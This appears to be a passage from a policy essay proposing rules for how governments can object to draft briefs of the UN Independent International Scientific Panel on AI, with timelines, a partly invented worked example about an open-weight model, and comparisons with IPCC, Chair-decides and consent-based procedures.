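| Panel's decision | Day 24 | Day 5 |
| Planned publication | Day 28 | Day 5 |
| Latest publication after a delay | Day 42 | Day 12 |

The standard track's 28 days come from the IMF's longest deadline, and the fast track's 48 hours come from the WHO's rule for disputed emergencies. Small governments would need more than 48 hours, so after a fast-track brief the authors should answer any correction that a state sends in the next 28 days and post a new version if the state is right. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already promised something similar. It will post updated versions of its brief on the Hugging Face breach at the same link and list the earlier ones below, according to its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents,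 Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* page.

The co-chairs are best placed to decide which briefs are urgent, but, like Antarctic states classifying their own projects, they would have an incentive to choose the label that brings less scrutiny. They should publish a reason for each decision, and the reviewers should record in the log whether they agreed. A reasonable test of urgency is whether readers could use the brief to protect themselves within the next month.

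Early notice of a brief's subject need not delay its publication. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, and the Panel published its brief on 21 September, at least seven weeks later. The Panel could have announced the subject while its members were still writing.

The annual report would follow the standard track. If the Panel sent out its draft on 15 March 2027, it could plan to publish on 12 April. Even with the longest possible delay, it could publish by 26 April, a week before the Global Dialogue. An IPCC-style procedure would need the draft 16 weeks earlier. AI would still advance during the model procedure. At the doubling rate the Panel has cited for software tasks, the full 42 days would amount to between a fifth and a third of a doubling.

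### A worked example

Suppose the Panel drafts a brief on how criminals misuse open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that such models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The United States, China and France are at the forefront of developing them, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, so a government that objected to the brief would probably have plenty of experts.

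The rest of the example is invented. The draft makes three statements that the model's home state dislikes:

- Fraudsters have used the model in 1,200 campaigns.
- Attackers can take over servers that run the model, through a flaw in a supporting software package.
- Users can remove the model's safeguards within hours.

The state replies that the figure is wrong, that nobody has fixed the flaw yet, and that the statement about safeguards will hurt its AI industry. It asks the Panel to hold the whole brief until a fix is ready. Most of the evidence is several months old, so the co-chairs have put the brief on the standard track.

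| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 22 February | The Panel sends out the draft and plans to publish on 22 March |
| 2 March | The state sends its objection and names the three passages |
| 3 March | The Panel draws three reviewers by lot. It tells the state that reputation is not a ground and offers to print a reply |
| 5 March | The software's developers confirm the flaw to the reviewers and expect to release a fix on 12 April |
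| 8 March | The period for objections ends, and no other state has objected |
| 10 March | The authors find that 1,200 was the number of victims and that there were 120 campaigns |
| 15 March | The reviewers advise cutting two sentences, which name the software and explain the attack. Published research describes the weakness without naming the software |
| 18 March | The Panel accepts the advice by majority vote |
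| 22 March | The Panel publishes the brief on time, with the corrected figure, a marked gap and the state's reply. The log opens |
| 12 April | The developers release the fix |
| 14 April | The Panel posts a new version with the two sentences restored |
| 3 May | The Global Dialogue opens, six weeks after publication |

The state was right about two of its three points, and the Panel addressed both without delaying the brief. Waiting for the fix would have delayed the brief by three weeks, a week longer than the procedure allows. If the brief had covered only the flaw, the Panel could have waited until 5 April, the latest date allowed, and then published a warning that left out the software's name and the method until the fix came out.

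Readers of the brief would learn that the safeguards are easy to remove and could read the government's answer beside that finding. The log would also include the correction, which would count in the state's favour the next time it objected, since the error was real.

This dispute is easier to settle than many real ones because the software's developers could confirm the flaw. If a government claimed that a passage exposed one of its intelligence sources, perhaps nobody outside its own services could confirm the claim.

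### The same objection under four other rules

Under an IPCC-type rule, review and approval would take 23 weeks, so a brief drafted by 22 February could not come out before 2 August. The objecting state could press for deleting the statement about safeguards without disproving it. Because a short brief has no underlying chapters, readers would have nowhere else in it to find the deleted statement.

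Under the Chair-decides rule of the International AI Safety Report, publication could go ahead on 22 March. A careful Chair would probably correct the figure and remove the two sentences, so the result might match that of the model procedure. But nobody independent would have checked the claim, which would matter if the Chair were mistaken or the state believed he was biased. A state without a nominee on the expert panel would not have seen the draft at all.

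The two-thirds rule gives different results for urgent and annual reports. Morse and colleagues would let a working group release an urgent report without asking the council, so the brief could appear on about 22 February, a month earlier than under the model procedure. It would also contain the wrong figure and the method of attack, unless its authors noticed the problems themselves. If the same material were in the annual report, the state could add a footnote but would need 26 other council members to vote with it to change any of the text.

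A rule like the one for marine research would require the home state's consent. If the state received the draft on 22 February, it would have until 22 June to answer and could refuse. If it did not answer, the Panel could publish on 22 August.

| Rule | Publication | Wrong figure | Method of attack | Statement on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model procedure | 22 March | Corrected | Removed until 14 April | Kept, with the state's reply |
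| IPCC-type approval | 2 August at the earliest | Probably corrected | Probably removed | Kept only if delegates accept the wording |
| Chair decides | 22 March | Probably corrected | The Chair chooses | Kept, perhaps with a dissent note |
| Two-thirds council, urgent report | About 22 February | Published, unless the authors notice | Published, unless the authors notice | Kept |
| Two-thirds council, annual report | In time for 3 May, if 27 states approve | Authors or 27 states can change it | Authors or 27 states can remove it | Kept unless 27 states vote to change it |
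| Marine-type consent | Never, if the state refuses | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Only the model procedure and the Chair-decides rule would deliver the brief well before the Global Dialogue and also probably keep the method of attack out of the first version. The Chair-decides rule is simpler and would cost less to run. It suits a body whose members all trust one person, and the International AI Safety Report could be such a body because it can choose its participants. The UN Panel reports to 193 governments, two of which voted against appointing its members, so an outside check is more useful there.

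### Where the procedure could fail

If a log entry read "classified information", the objecting state's rivals would learn that the authors had written something true. The log should therefore use one label, "sensitive detail", for classified information, trade secrets and attack methods. The IMF deletes the same debt-risk results from many countries' reports for a similar reason. A single label makes the log less informative, but readers would still see which state objected, what kind of remedy it received and when the Panel would reconsider the redaction.

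Some governments will refuse to show the reviewers anything, so the reviewers can check only whether the detail is already public and whether the study needs it. I would let such a state have the passage redacted if the authors can reach the same conclusion without it. If they can't, the passage should stay in unless the possible harm is very large, because otherwise any government could remove a finding by calling it secret. This rule will sometimes expose a real secret, but a state can reduce that risk by showing the material to one reviewer from a country it trusts.

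Sending governments a draft that describes an unfixed software flaw carries a risk, because a government could exploit the flaw. The authors should tell the software's developers first and circulate the technical detail only after the developers have had a few days to respond.

Reviewers can also favor particular states, and drawing them by lot reduces the chance that this decides a case. Suppose three of the 15 people on the list would always side with a certain state. If the Panel draws three reviewers at random, the chance that at least two are sympathetic is 37 in 455, or about 8%. If the state could pick one sympathetic reviewer and the other two were drawn at random from the rest, the chance would rise to 25 in 91, or about 27%. Letting both sides choose a reviewer is common in arbitration, but here it would make it easier for a state to win a case it should lose.

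Random selection doesn't help if most of the people on the list share a bias, such as sympathy for the AI industry. Oweke points out that four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The Panel should exclude a company's employees from any case about its products, and probably its competitors' employees too, which would shrink an already small pool. A bad group of reviewers can do only limited damage, however, because they can only give advice and a state can gain at most 14 days.

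The procedure can do little if a state retaliates by withholding access to models, which would mainly threaten tests of closed ones. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued an export-control directive that made Anthropic disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount. The directive was unrelated to any scientific study, but it showed how quickly a government can make a model unavailable to everyone. Authors should finish any test that depends on a company's cooperation, and save the results, before they send a draft to the company's home state, although the state could still withhold access for later studies.

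Finally, governments tend to use the rights they have, as they did when they sent thousands of comments on a single IPCC summary. Panel members had already spent far more time on their work than they expected, Maria Ressa told the General Assembly in June 2026, and they could not answer thousands of formal objections. Three limits would keep the number down:

- An objection may cover no more than five passages.
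- The reviewers reject at once any objection that names no passage or offers no reason.
- A state that twice in a year objects without any evidence loses its right to a delay for the following year, though it may still send corrections.

Even with these limits, the number of objections would probably rise, and some would be tactical. But states can already object informally, such as by lobbying members or threatening to cut funding. Those methods leave no public record and favour governments with large diplomatic staffs. I think a small increase in weak objections is worth accepting to move some of that pressure into a public log. This is a guess, because no international scientific body has tried the combination.

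### What the UN Panel could adopt itself

The Panel could adopt most of this procedure without governments' approval. The UN General Assembly lets the Panel choose the timing and subjects of its thematic briefs, set up working groups and "consult informally with external experts", which could cover reviewers. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the Panel might set up a way to consult experts and stakeholders outside its membership, so the idea would not surprise governments.

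The European Union already has an expert panel that writes rules like these. Under *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the experts who advise on the EU's AI law adopt their rules of procedure by simple majority, in agreement with their secretariat, and review them at least every two years. The UN Panel could copy the two-year review. It has less reason to require its secretariat's agreement, since governments wanted the UN's staff to support the Panel without steering it.

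| The Panel could adopt now | The General Assembly would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Notice of subjects and drafts | A permanent right for states, which the Panel could not withdraw |
| The list of grounds and the limit on delays | Regular UN money for reviewers |
| Volunteer reviewers, drawn by lot | A conflict-of-interest committee with authority over members whom the Assembly appointed |
| Corrections, redactions and printed replies | Pooled funding and a separate secretariat |
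| The log and the fast track | Any duty on states to give evidence or explain a refusal |

Money is the main obstacle to doing it all at once, because reviewers' pay would have to come from voluntary contributions. If one government paid the reviewers, others would have reason to distrust them. The Panel could start with volunteers and a short list of reviewers, and ask the Assembly for a budget later.

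Some states may object that the Panel has no authority to give governments a role that the resolution left out. In 2025, Global North countries opposed any channel for government influence, and a promise to delay a study for up to 14 days would be a narrow one. The best answer is that the Panel would keep control over the text and could drop the procedure if it went wrong. India and Russia want the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate, so they might welcome a fixed period for raising objections about the mandate.

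Asking the Assembly to write the procedure into the Panel's terms of reference would be riskier. Once governments reopen the text in the 2027 review, a state could propose replacing a 14-day delay with a right of approval. Under consensus, other states might accept a compromise to get any resolution. If the Panel had already run its own procedure, it could show governments a working alternative.

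The Panel has time for a trial. It could publish its rules in January or February 2027 and apply them to the draft annual report in March. It could take questions at its next briefing to the Assembly. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, will be consulting governments over the same months. They could also hear complaints about the rules. By September the log would cover one annual report and perhaps a few briefs. That would be enough to reveal an obvious flaw, such as a flood of objections or reviewers who missed every deadline, but too little to tell whether states with real secrets trusted the procedure.
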